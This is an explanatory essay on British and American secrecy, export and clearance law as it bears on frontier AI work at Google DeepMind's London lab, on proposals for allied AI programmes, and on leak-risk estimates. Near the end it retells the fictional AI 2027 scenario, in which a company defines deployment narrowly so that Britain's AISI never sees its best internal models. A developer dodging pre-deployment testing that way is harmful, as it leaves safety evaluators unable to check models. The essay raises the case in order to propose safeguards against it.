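Two British unions want to represent about 1,000 of Google DeepMind's London staff. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* lists their demands, which include an end to American and Israeli military use of Google's AI and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. In one union, 98% of the members who voted at DeepMind backed the bid, though this is weak evidence of support among colleagues who had not joined. Talks with the company failed, and on 12 November the unions asked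 the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

Winning union recognition would not by itself give staff a say over military contracts, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays. But a government cannot clear researchers who refuse vetting, so a secret project in London would lose some people who chose not to take part, as well as those it excluded by nationality.

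### British powers over private research

None of the main British security laws lets a minister declare an unpublished private training method secret merely because it is dangerous. The Patents Act comes closest, but it applies only if somebody files for a patent.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly punishes officials and government contractors who make damaging disclosures of information they hold because of their jobs, with a maximum sentence of two years. It covers confidential information that Britain has obtained from another country, so an official who leaked an American AI training recipe could go to prison. A researcher who invented the recipe at a private company did not get it through government work, and the Act gives ministers no power to classify what she knows. Ministers could bring her later work under the Act by certifying an agreement with the United States, because people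 who supply goods or services under a certified agreement count as government contractors.

Under the National Security Act 2023, a person can receive a life sentence for passing on information restricted to protect Britain's safety or interests, and up to fourteen years for passing on trade secrets. Both offences require a link to a foreign power, such as acting for it or intending to benefit it. A researcher who sold Google's methods to Chinese intelligence could face a long prison sentence, but one who posted them online because she believed in open science would probably commit neither offence. The United States is also a foreign power under the Act, so an employee who secretly gave Google's methods to American officials could be prosecuted. The Act does not make research secret, however, so Google can lawfully hand over its own methods.

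The Patents Act 1977 lets the state impose secrecy on private inventions. If a patent application contains the kinds of information ministers have listed as sensitive, the patent office can forbid the applicant to publish it or share it with specified people. Disobeying is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Ministers must review the ban within nine months and at least once a year after that. Google can avoid these restrictions by keeping an invention as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

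Export control could stop the recipe from leaving Britain without making it secret inside the country. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can require a licence to send listed technology abroad, even from one part of a company to another. The British lists do not appear to include frontier models in general. Britain also has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so a researcher in London can usually show controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office. Under the Act, ministers may restrict ordinary scientific communication and publication only as far as necessary.

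The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or attach conditions to the purchase of companies and assets, including ideas and software. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They cannot use it to reverse Google's purchase of DeepMind, which happened years before the period the Act covers. It would not obviously help with the London recipe either, because if Google already owns the method, it acquires nothing new when it moves the files to California.

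Parliament has gone further in one field, uranium enrichment. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lets ministers prohibit disclosures about it, including disclosures about the technology of a company such as Urenco. A similar power over AI would need new legislation.

### What American law could reach

American law would affect the London team mainly through Google. Officials could make secrecy a condition of a contract, or send the company a letter requiring an export licence, as they did with Anthropic. Google could then cut off London's access to the shared files within minutes. The government could also put commercial pressure on Google. Mint reported that when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for classified use, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products.

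American export rules cover almost anything physically in the United States, including files on American servers, regardless of where it came from. If the London team sent its method to Texas, sending the same file back to London would be an American export. The copy that never left London would not come under those rules just because there was another copy in Texas.

Some US rules also apply to Americans abroad. ITAR limits the weapons-related help they can give foreigners, and the Commerce Department restricts their support for certain foreign military intelligence services and weapons programmes. Neither rule generally prevents an American from working on a civilian AI model in London.

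US prosecutors can sometimes charge foreigners too. Julian Assange, an Australian who had acted outside the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose American defence secrets. But he had published documents leaked from the US government, while the London researchers would be repeating their own work. A British court might also refuse to extradite them if their conduct was not a crime in Britain.

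### Models made abroad with American chips

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made entirely abroad. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American equipment. If the rule covers that kind of chip and its buyer, the factory needs an American licence to sell it, even though the chip never enters the United States. The US Commerce Department used the rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips.

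A direct product is the immediate result of using a particular technology or piece of software. The rule can also cover what a plant produces if the plant, or a major part of it, is itself a direct product of listed American technology. It is actually several rules, each with its own list of technologies, products and destinations or buyers, so using an American tool does not by itself bring everything made with it under American control.

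To apply the foreign direct product rule to a model trained in Britain, Commerce would have to treat the data centre as a plant, its chips as a major part of the plant, and the weights as the plant's product. The Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule took a similar approach to certain weights made abroad with advanced chips. No other published version of the foreign direct product rule clearly covers the weights of a general commercial model, so a model that Google DeepMind trained entirely in Britain would probably fall outside it. Commerce could write a new version without waiting for Congress.

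The London recipe is even harder to cover. Researchers may have tested it on American chips, but it isn't obviously the immediate product of a chip the way a set of weights might be.

American export rules can also cover foreign models built on American ones. A foreign product generally comes under these rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations. If the US government put an American lab's weights on the control list, a British company that retrained them would have to work out how much of the new model's value came from those weights, and there is no agreed way to do that.

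### Foreign owners and cleared companies

A company needs a facility clearance and cleared employees before it can hold classified documents. The United States will not give a facility clearance to a company under foreign ownership, control or influence until the owner accepts limits on its power over the company. BAE Systems, a British arms maker, owns a large American subsidiary that works on classified contracts under a special security agreement. The parent has representatives on the subsidiary's board, but cleared American directors oversee security, and the parent cannot see the classified work. A proxy agreement is stricter and gives the owner's voting rights to cleared Americans.

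Officials normally have to decide that the national interest justifies sharing the most sensitive information with a company under a special security agreement. Congress has removed that step for many companies with owners in Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

These rules do not block Google itself, which is American, but they do affect its London office. An American facility clearance is available only to a company organised and located in the United States or its territories, so only Britain could clear the London site.

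Britain has its own facility clearance for companies that hold material classified Secret or above. Officials examine foreign ownership and expect cleared British nationals to manage security. American ownership does not disqualify a company. Until 2021, a consortium 51% owned by the American company Lockheed Martin managed the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and makes Britain's nuclear warheads.

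Google DeepMind would be a more awkward case. The British government owned the warhead secrets and kept them at its own sites, whereas Google owns the laboratory's methods, and the laboratory's researchers share files with colleagues in California every day. If Britain gave the laboratory secrets, it would want to separate the London site from Google's head office, which pays for the work. It would also worry about American legal demands, since US investigators can require an American cloud company to produce data that it controls in another country. Keeping the data on servers in London would therefore offer little protection if engineers in Mountain View held the passwords.

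### The London team on Tuesday

Suppose a British, a Canadian, a French and an Indian citizen invented the training method in London, and nobody there has a security clearance. On Monday the Pentagon classifies the recipe as Secret. Assume the classification is lawful because the Pentagon paid for the Texas model under a contract that gives it control of the recipe.

| Researcher | No foreigners | Release to Britain | Five Eyes release | Joint US–UK classification |
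|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | No access | Once cleared | Once cleared | Once cleared |
| Canadian | No access | Only with US consent | Once cleared | Only if both governments consent |
| French | No access | Only with US consent | Only with US consent | Only if both governments consent |
| Indian | No access | Only with US consent | Only with US consent | Only if both governments consent |

None of the four researchers has access on Tuesday, whichever rule applies. Vetting takes weeks at best, and a cleared employer or a government department has to sponsor the application. Britain normally expects about five years' residence for the clearance that gives regular access to Secret material. The researchers would also need an approved room and computer for reading it.

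Under the no-foreigners rule, Google closes the shared folder and ends the calls with Texas, but the four still remember the method. No British law makes it secret, and the American order's penalties do not apply to them. Google can tell them not to use or discuss the method because it is a company trade secret, and this duty in their contracts probably restrains them more than either government could.

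Google would need to be careful about restricting access by nationality, because the Equality Act 2010 forbids British employers to treat staff worse on that basis. If an American in the London office kept her access while her French colleague lost his, he might have a claim. The Act makes exceptions for proportionate steps to safeguard national security and for arrangements that British ministers have approved, but a company that was only following an American order might not qualify for either.

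If the United States releases the work to Britain, the British researcher could return to it once her government has cleared her. Britain may not bring in the other three without American consent, because the United States remains the originator.

A Five Eyes release would also cover the Canadian. Perversely, it could make a cleared official in Wellington who has never trained a model eligible to read the recipe, while two of its four inventors remained ineligible. The United States has agreements with France and India on protecting military secrets, so it could lawfully approve those two as well. But it would ordinarily want each inventor's home government to vouch for them, even though they may have lived in London for years, and French or Indian officials might reasonably ask to see what their citizen had been cleared to read.

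Joint classification would benefit the two governments more than the team. Britain would probably need a contract with Google to have something of its own to classify. The researchers would then be government contractors, and the Official Secrets Act would cover what they learned through that work. British ministers would have a formal say in whether to admit the French and Indian researchers, though Washington could still refuse. Ministers could also approve Google's exclusion of them, which would remove the researchers' best legal complaint and could leave them worse off than under a purely American classification.

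Researchers who know a classified method might leave Google DeepMind. An Indian researcher on a sponsored work visa who lost her job would normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor. British courts stop former employees from taking trade secrets to a rival but let them use their general skill and knowledge. The two are hard to separate when the knowledge is of a training recipe. Some of this knowledge may already have left the company. Nolan names three prominent London researchers, including John Jumper, who recently left for Anthropic. Officials who classified a Google method would have to find out which former employees knew it and where they now worked.

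### Four ways to keep the work going

Google could move the secret work into a walled-off American unit with cleared staff. This is the quickest choice because the company already has American sites and would need no agreement with Britain, but it also loses the most knowledge. The unit's staff could read everything the London researchers wrote, but the London researchers would see none of the unit's work and might waste months on ideas it had already tried. They might also publish something the unit was keeping secret, because nobody could tell them what to avoid.

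A cleared British site would let at least the British researcher stay on the project, and releasing the work to the Five Eyes countries would let the Canadian stay too. Britain would have to approve the building, its network and Google's promises about head office, which could take many months. Researchers there could no longer run experiments from home or ask just anyone in the company for help. Large experiments would also need a secure connection to an accredited data centre, probably in the United States.

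Joint classification makes sense as an addition to a cleared site. Britain and the United States could write one classification guide for the recipe, as Australia and the United States did for SILEX. Britain would gain influence over access and publication, but Google would have to satisfy both governments. Joint classification is too slow for an emergency unless officials agree the terms in advance.

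Moving the researchers to the United States would solve only part of the problem, because they would still be foreign nationals. A French citizen in Texas would need a green card to be exempt from the deemed export rule. Even with one, he would normally need American citizenship to get a clearance, and he could usually apply for citizenship only after five years as a permanent resident. People born in India often wait many years for a green card.

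The United States makes a rare exception for foreigners whose unusual skills it urgently needs. Officials may authorise limited access up to the Secret level, but only to information they could release to that person's country. The French researcher might therefore get access to the recipe if it was releasable to France, but not if officials had marked it NOFORN.

A cleared British site with a Five Eyes release is probably the best of these options for keeping the team's expertise, but it would still exclude half the team. Washington and London could keep more of the team by agreeing to admit named inventors from other countries after vetting each one. This exception would be small, and easier to defend because the inventors already know the secret.

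### American laboratories' London offices

OpenAI has an arrangement similar to DeepMind's, but much smaller. *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, describes how OpenAI's British company does research for its American parent, which repays its costs plus a margin. The British company's average number of staff doubled in 2025, from 55 to 110, and its research spending rose from £48.2 million to £117.8 million. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) puts total staff costs at £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards.

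OpenAI could isolate an office of that size more easily than Google could isolate the laboratory where much of its AI research began. But if a few of the 110 staff know something essential, isolating even a small office could do a lot of damage, and the figure of £2.3 million per head suggests that OpenAI thinks some of them do. The parent company presumably owns what they invent, so Britain would be in the same weak legal position as with Google.

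### Australia's bid to host Anthropic

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, offered Anthropic a "second home" in the country, citing its political and geological stability, infrastructure and Five Eyes membership, according to the Lowy Institute. Anthropic signed a lease for its first Australian data centre, in Queensland, on 16 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre*. The site should open in 2027.

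The campus has a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, which would make it one of the largest in the world. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* cites a Reuters report in which one source said the campus would run models for customers rather than train them. If so, copies of the weights may be stored in Australia, but the training recipe would not have to leave California. Hosting the servers would not give the Australian government a right to copy the weights or even to use the model on special terms.

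It also would not protect Australia from an export order. An order like the June 2026 directive could stop Anthropic from installing a new model in Queensland. If the weights became classified, the company might have to remove them or get the building accredited.

Anthropic's agreement with the Australian government may be more immediately useful. The company promised to share findings on its models' abilities and risks and to take part in joint safety evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government*. Australia could then get test results, and perhaps supervised use of the models, without relying on AISI.

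If Anthropic also moved researchers to Australia, they would face a restriction that its London researchers do not. A 2024 Australian law requires a permit to share controlled technology with foreigners inside the country, but exempts citizens of certain friendly countries, including France but not India. If Australia added training recipes to its controlled technologies, the French member of the London team could work in Sydney without a permit under that law, but her Indian colleague would need one.

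## Proposals for a secret AI programme shared with allies

The United States could build an AI model with its allies instead of deciding which of them may see a finished American one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a pact like the wartime agreement on the atomic bomb. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, prefers a project that allied governments and companies would fund jointly and the US government would run. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy consultant, would let British and Australian researchers train their own models on US government supercomputers. No government has adopted any of these proposals, although the supercomputing programme in Sofi's proposal has since admitted Japan.

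### Aschenbrenner's wartime pact

Aschenbrenner published his proposal in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to surpass human abilities by about 2030, and the US government to take charge of developing it by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as Pentagon contractors, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

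Allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised that neither country would use it against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other democracies would contribute their wider industry.

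For security, the few hundred core researchers would move to a secret site and work in a SCIF, a sealed facility approved for highly classified material. They would accept intrusive vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The data centres would be in the United States.

Aschenbrenner says much less about what allies would receive. He expects them to check American power, but does not say whether Britain would hold the weights, use the model or merely be consulted. The consent rule is the most definite power he offers them. It would be hard to apply because a military might use a model thousands of times a day, mostly for routine work, whereas dropping a bomb is a single decision. Britain and the United States would have to agree beforehand which uses needed consent.

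He also proposes a wider offer to other countries, including non-democracies, modelled on the American promise of civil nuclear help in the 1950s. These countries would share in the peaceful benefits of the technology, and the coalition would promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

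Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection has lost some force, because Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that by May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he checked had come true, gained support or were on track. The political forecasts had done much worse. The laboratories had not merged and no coalition of democracies had formed, though some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

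Dubach also objects to the nuclear comparison, because a thief can copy model weights but not uranium or plutonium. This is a reason both to tighten secrecy and to doubt the pact, which might never recover from a single leak.

### Belfield's partnership and the F-35

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a more detailed plan. The members would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies, including chipmakers and the main AI developers, would also take part. Belfield leaves out China because he thinks the risk of espionage would be too high.

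The members would commit money to buy the next generation of AI chips before they were made. They would use the chips to build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, they would pay for a larger data centre and a new model, probably every one to two years. Private developers might eventually join because the partnership would get the most advanced chips first.

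Allies could use the resulting model by sending requests to a central service, which would keep the weights in one place. Alternatively, the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. Inspectors would check that licence holders did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model. Belfield compares this arrangement to a central enrichment plant that sends reactor fuel to power stations under supervision.

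The US government would make the decisions. Allies could object or withdraw, but would probably have no vote. American security agencies would guard the data centres and vet the staff, to a standard meant to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services. Belfield warns that this level of security would slow research and make recruitment harder, since it could mean citizenship rules, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones.

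His preferred model for the partnership is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35. Allies joined in three tiers, according to how much they paid. Their tier affected how much technology they received, what work their companies could bid for and when they got the aircraft. An AI version might give a top-tier ally the weights, a middle-tier ally unsupervised use and a lower-tier ally supervised use with a limit on computing time.

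The programme's history is less encouraging for allies than this outline suggests. Britain was the only partner in the top tier, yet in 2009 American officials said that no partner would receive the aircraft's source code. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, which had paid into the programme and made parts for it, because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system. Belfield himself notes the programme's notorious delays and overspending. (He puts its initial development cost at $400 billion, but that is closer to the cost of developing the aircraft and buying the whole American fleet.)

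Belfield ranks an allied project above both a private project and a purely American one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks it below an American project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

One of his arguments looks weaker than it did in 2024. He expected data centres to become so expensive that even the largest companies would risk their survival by building them, giving Washington a reason to share the cost with allies. But companies have found much of the money themselves. Dubach cites Stargate, a four-year, $500 billion investment plan involving OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. If private investors will pay, allied governments have less to offer in exchange for access.

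### Opening the Genesis Mission to AUKUS

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The US Energy Department leads the mission, which combines the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories into a platform for AI-assisted science. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, complained in March that the order detailed how American companies could get access to the platform but gave foreign partners a single vague sentence. By then the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American.

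Sofi wants Congress to extend one of the routes for companies, the Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, to Australia and Britain. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory and an outside partner work on a project together, and the contract settles who owns the results. Each ally would have its own framework with the United States, under shared AUKUS rules. Officials would give advance approval to research on agreed defence priorities, such as quantum computing and autonomous vehicles, and consider exploratory research case by case. They would notify Congress of any very large allocation of computing time.

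The ally would receive computing power rather than an American model. If the Australian navy trained a model on its own submarine recordings, Australia would own the model and decide who else could have it. Technical safeguards would stop American officials from opening it on their own. The laboratories would adapt the access controls, audit records and sealed computing areas that they already use for classified research.

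This promise of Australian control conflicts with another part of the plan. Sofi says the models would remain under American arms export rules, with limits on transfers to third countries. Australia might therefore own a model and still need American permission to give it to Japan. The two governments would have to exempt such models from the usual rules or admit that Australian control was only partial.

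Sofi also says researchers would need vetting twice because the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's clearances. That overstates the problem, since their 2002 treaty lets each government vouch for its own people. But an American nuclear laboratory might well want to make further checks.

In June 2026, soon after Sofi wrote, Japan became the programme's first foreign partner, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Jamison (2026), in *DOE, Japan Launch $1B Partnership Under Genesis Mission*, reports that each country committed $500 million and that researchers on 11 joint teams will be able to use American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. The teams' subjects include fusion, biotechnology, materials and particle physics.

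The US-Japan agreement on the Genesis Mission includes a provision to give each country's researchers the same permissions as domestic researchers, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts*. The two governments were still discussing how to share important data. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, expected to announce more partners later in the year and said they would be strong allies that shared American commitments to scientific integrity and democracy.

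Japan reached its agreement without belonging to AUKUS or Five Eyes. The agreement shows that the Energy Department can give an ally computing time, at least for civil science, without the new law Sofi wants. It is much weaker evidence that the department would let an ally bring in secret military data.

The mission has also become more military. In July the Pentagon and other agencies joined, and the new research goals include speeding up the design of weapons components, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon planned to spend more than $200 million on the mission in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the following year. The military work makes the programme more useful for AUKUS but also gives officials more reason to keep foreigners out of parts of it.

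Sofi warned that allies would find it harder to join once American companies were established. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that by October companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. An ally that wanted to use these contributions might need the companies' agreement as well as the government's.

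### The case for an American-only programme

An American-only programme would let the United States decide later whether to share a model, whereas it cannot take back weights or a training recipe that an ally has already received. The programme would need no treaty or agreement on release markings, and officials could react to a dangerous result without consulting six other governments. Sofi estimates that the United States controls 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, so it may not need much allied help.

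Security is the other main argument. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national project might work, says that foreign intelligence services have probably penetrated the leading American laboratories already. If so, the government has a lot of security work to do at home before it takes responsibility for buildings and staff in London or Tokyo. Belfield accepts that a national project would probably be the most secure, and says that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs haunts discussions of allied access. He adds that several Americans spied on the Manhattan Project too.

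*America's Superintelligence Project* warns that Chinese components could expose a national data centre to sabotage or surveillance. It adds that most advanced chips come from Taiwan and that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. If the United States ran the programme alone, it would therefore still depend on allies for equipment while keeping the equipment's purpose secret from them.

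Belfield thinks the US government is unlikely to nationalise the AI companies, because buying them would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would lead to long court cases. The government would therefore have to work through the companies, which employ many foreigners. An American-only programme that excluded these employees would lose some of the companies' expertise.

### The case for allied AI without the United States

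In June 2026, foreign users of Fable 5 lost access to it because of a letter from an official in Washington. An ally that runs its own model cannot lose it this way, which is the best argument for independence. The argument holds even if the ally's model is somewhat weaker than the best American ones, because a model on British servers could still translate intercepted messages or search intelligence reports during a dispute with the United States.

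Europe already seems to be moving its most sensitive work to home-grown systems. GMF expects European governments to put more of their national security data on these systems while businesses continue to use American products. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, and its German counterpart has made a similar change.

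Belfield describes a more ambitious project that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. By keeping these resources for themselves, the allies could slow an American programme as well as build their own. He considers this a second-best plan, useful mainly as a threat that might persuade Washington to let them join its programme. Its weakness is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection from China, which neither Britain nor France could easily replace.

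*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also explores joint development among several countries. Its 29 contributors include the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of the Paris Peace Forum.

The United States Studies Centre in Sydney argues that Australia should not try to build a frontier model. It cites a forecast that training one will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027, and notes that France, Japan, South Korea, India and others have spent billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. It says a second-rate model is a disadvantage when finding malicious software or supporting troops.

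It proposes instead that Australia influence how the United States shares its models. Australia could ask for trusted allies to have priority, or for a tiered system in which security agencies and vetted organisations get the most powerful models for defensive work. Independent experts, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, would check claims that a model was unsafe before the United States blocked it. Meanwhile, Australia would invest in its strengths, such as critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data.

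This is probably the right priority for a country of Australia's size, because better access would help within months, while a new model might never catch up. But persuasion may not be enough. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted Anthropic model, and the June order exempted no ally. Australia would have a stronger position if it made access a condition of supplying minerals and data centre sites, but the centre does not go as far as recommending this.

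### Do more members mean more leaks?

The simplest objection to any coalition is that each new member is another place from which secrets can leak. Nobody knows how likely a leak is, but suppose each country that holds a model's weights has a 2% chance of leaking them in any year. Over five years, one country would have a 9.6% chance of a leak (1 − 0.98⁵). If five countries held the weights and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 39.7% (1 − 0.98²⁵).

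Other assumptions give quite different results.

| Arrangement | Assumed yearly risk | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One country holds the weights | 2% | 9.6% |
| Five hold them, with independent risks | 2% each | 39.7% |
| Five hold them on a shared security system | 1% for the system, plus 1% for each country | 26.0% |
| One holds them and four allies use the model remotely | 2%, plus 0.2% for each ally | 13.2% |
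| Five hold them, and one is careless | 2% for four countries, 10% for one | 60.6% |

In the shared system, half of each country's original risk comes from software that all five use. A flaw in that software threatens all five together, so the risk is counted once instead of five times. But connecting the countries also gives an intruder more ways in. If that raised the yearly risk to the system from 1% to 5%, the advantage would disappear.

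Remote use is much safer because allied offices never hold the file. The extra 0.2% covers the risk of an intruder breaking into the American computers through an ally's account, but not the risk of distillation from the model's answers.

The last row matters most when choosing members. A single country with a yearly risk of 10% has a 41.0% chance of a leak in five years, slightly more than all five careful countries together. Admitting one high-risk country for political reasons could therefore reduce a coalition's security more than admitting several careful ones.

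The worse American security is, the less excluding allies reduces the risk of a leak. If the penetration described in *America's Superintelligence Project* meant a 20% yearly risk of a leak in the United States, the total chance of a leak would be 67.2% even without allies. Adding four careful allies with their own copies would raise that to 78.1%, an increase of about 11 percentage points instead of 30.

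These calculations apply better to model weights than to a training recipe, which people can remember. For a recipe, the number of people who know it probably matters more than the number of countries that share it. If researchers in London invented it, excluding Britain would not remove the risk that one of them discloses it.

### What allies bring

Allied researchers would be the hardest contribution for Washington to replace, but the United States already benefits from many of them through American companies. The British government cannot offer Google DeepMind's staff or methods as its own. It could offer to give the researchers security clearances quickly, protect the London site and make the work lawful there, all of which a secret programme would need.

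Chip supply gives allies more bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. GMF doubts that any export control on frontier AI could work without such partners. But ASML's machines contain American components, so a Dutch threat to withhold the machines could provoke an American threat to withhold the parts.

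Computing sites are easier to replace. Canada or Norway can offer cheap electricity, but Belfield would put the main data centres in the United States because spreading them across countries would raise costs and weaken security. Foreign sites make more sense for running a finished model close to its users.

Allies can also check American work. A tester whose career does not depend on the programme's success may be more willing to report that a model is unsafe. But the tester has to know that the model exists. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race to build superintelligence, an American company has promised to show its models to Britain's AISI before deployment. It defines deployment as release outside the company, then keeps its best models for its own research, so AISI learns nothing about them. An agreement could prevent this by requiring access when training ends or internal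 use begins, whichever comes first.

### Can a promise to share bind the United States?

A treaty would bind the United States in international law, but Congress can override a treaty within American law by passing a later statute. A president's promise gave Britain little protection once Congress had legislated in 1946. In the interim deal of January 1948, Britain also gave up its wartime right to consent to the bomb's use. A treaty on AI could require notice before either government withdrew, but a British minister could not ask an American court to order the handover of a model that officials had classified.

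Belfield's idea of paying for one data centre at a time offers a practical remedy. If allies received access to each model before paying for the next data centre, the United States would lose future payments by breaking its promise. This would only deter the US government if the amounts mattered to it, which is doubtful while private investors are so willing to pay. Allies might do better to supply chip equipment in stages on the same terms.

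Belfield also discusses chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. He mainly wants to stop the misuse of smuggled chips, but allies could use the same method to block a new model until the United States shared the previous one. Manufacturers would first have to build the feature into advanced chips. The United States would probably refuse to let one small ally halt its most important defence project, and the keys would not control a model that had already been trained.

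A copy of the weights on allied soil would be the most reliable guarantee, because Washington could not switch it off. It would also increase the risk of a leak the most. With the 2% figure, a single extra copy in Britain would raise the five-year chance of a leak from 9.6% to 18.3%. Remote use would add much less risk but leave Britain dependent on American goodwill. Governments would have to decide how much security to give up for independence, and Britain and the United States would probably disagree.

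### Would a closed coalition speed up a race with China?

China might see a secret allied programme as an attempt to gain a permanent military advantage, and respond by spending more, stealing the weights or taking fewer precautions with its own models. Aschenbrenner thinks a clear lead would instead give democracies time to work on safety, but it would do so only if the leader were willing to slow down and its rival had not stolen the work. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the weights from an American company that has told only a small group what its model can do, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. This is a plausible account of how secrecy could fail and still make relations worse.

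Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less than an American one. Washington would find it hard to persuade several governments to plan a surprise attack in secret. The partners would also have to tell one another when they were training a model and what tests it had passed, and could pass some of that information to Beijing. However, this argument depends on fairly open debate among the members. If they hid the programme's existence, as Roosevelt and Churchill did with the atomic bomb, China would get little of this reassurance and would face a larger group of rivals that controlled nearly all the advanced chip supply.

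Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Members could still use safe AI. The two governments do not trust each other, so each would need ways to verify that the other was complying. Secret data centres would make verification much harder, so a hidden allied programme could rule out such an agreement even if the allies later wanted one.

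The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* recommends that the United States start preparing now to coordinate with its adversaries. Belfield also hopes his partnership would eventually reach agreements to coordinate with China, but leaves them until the fifth and last stage, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining private and national projects. By then China would have had years to respond to being left out. The partners could reduce that risk by announcing the programme at the start and offering to let inspectors confirm the size of its data centres, which would not require revealing the weights or the recipe.
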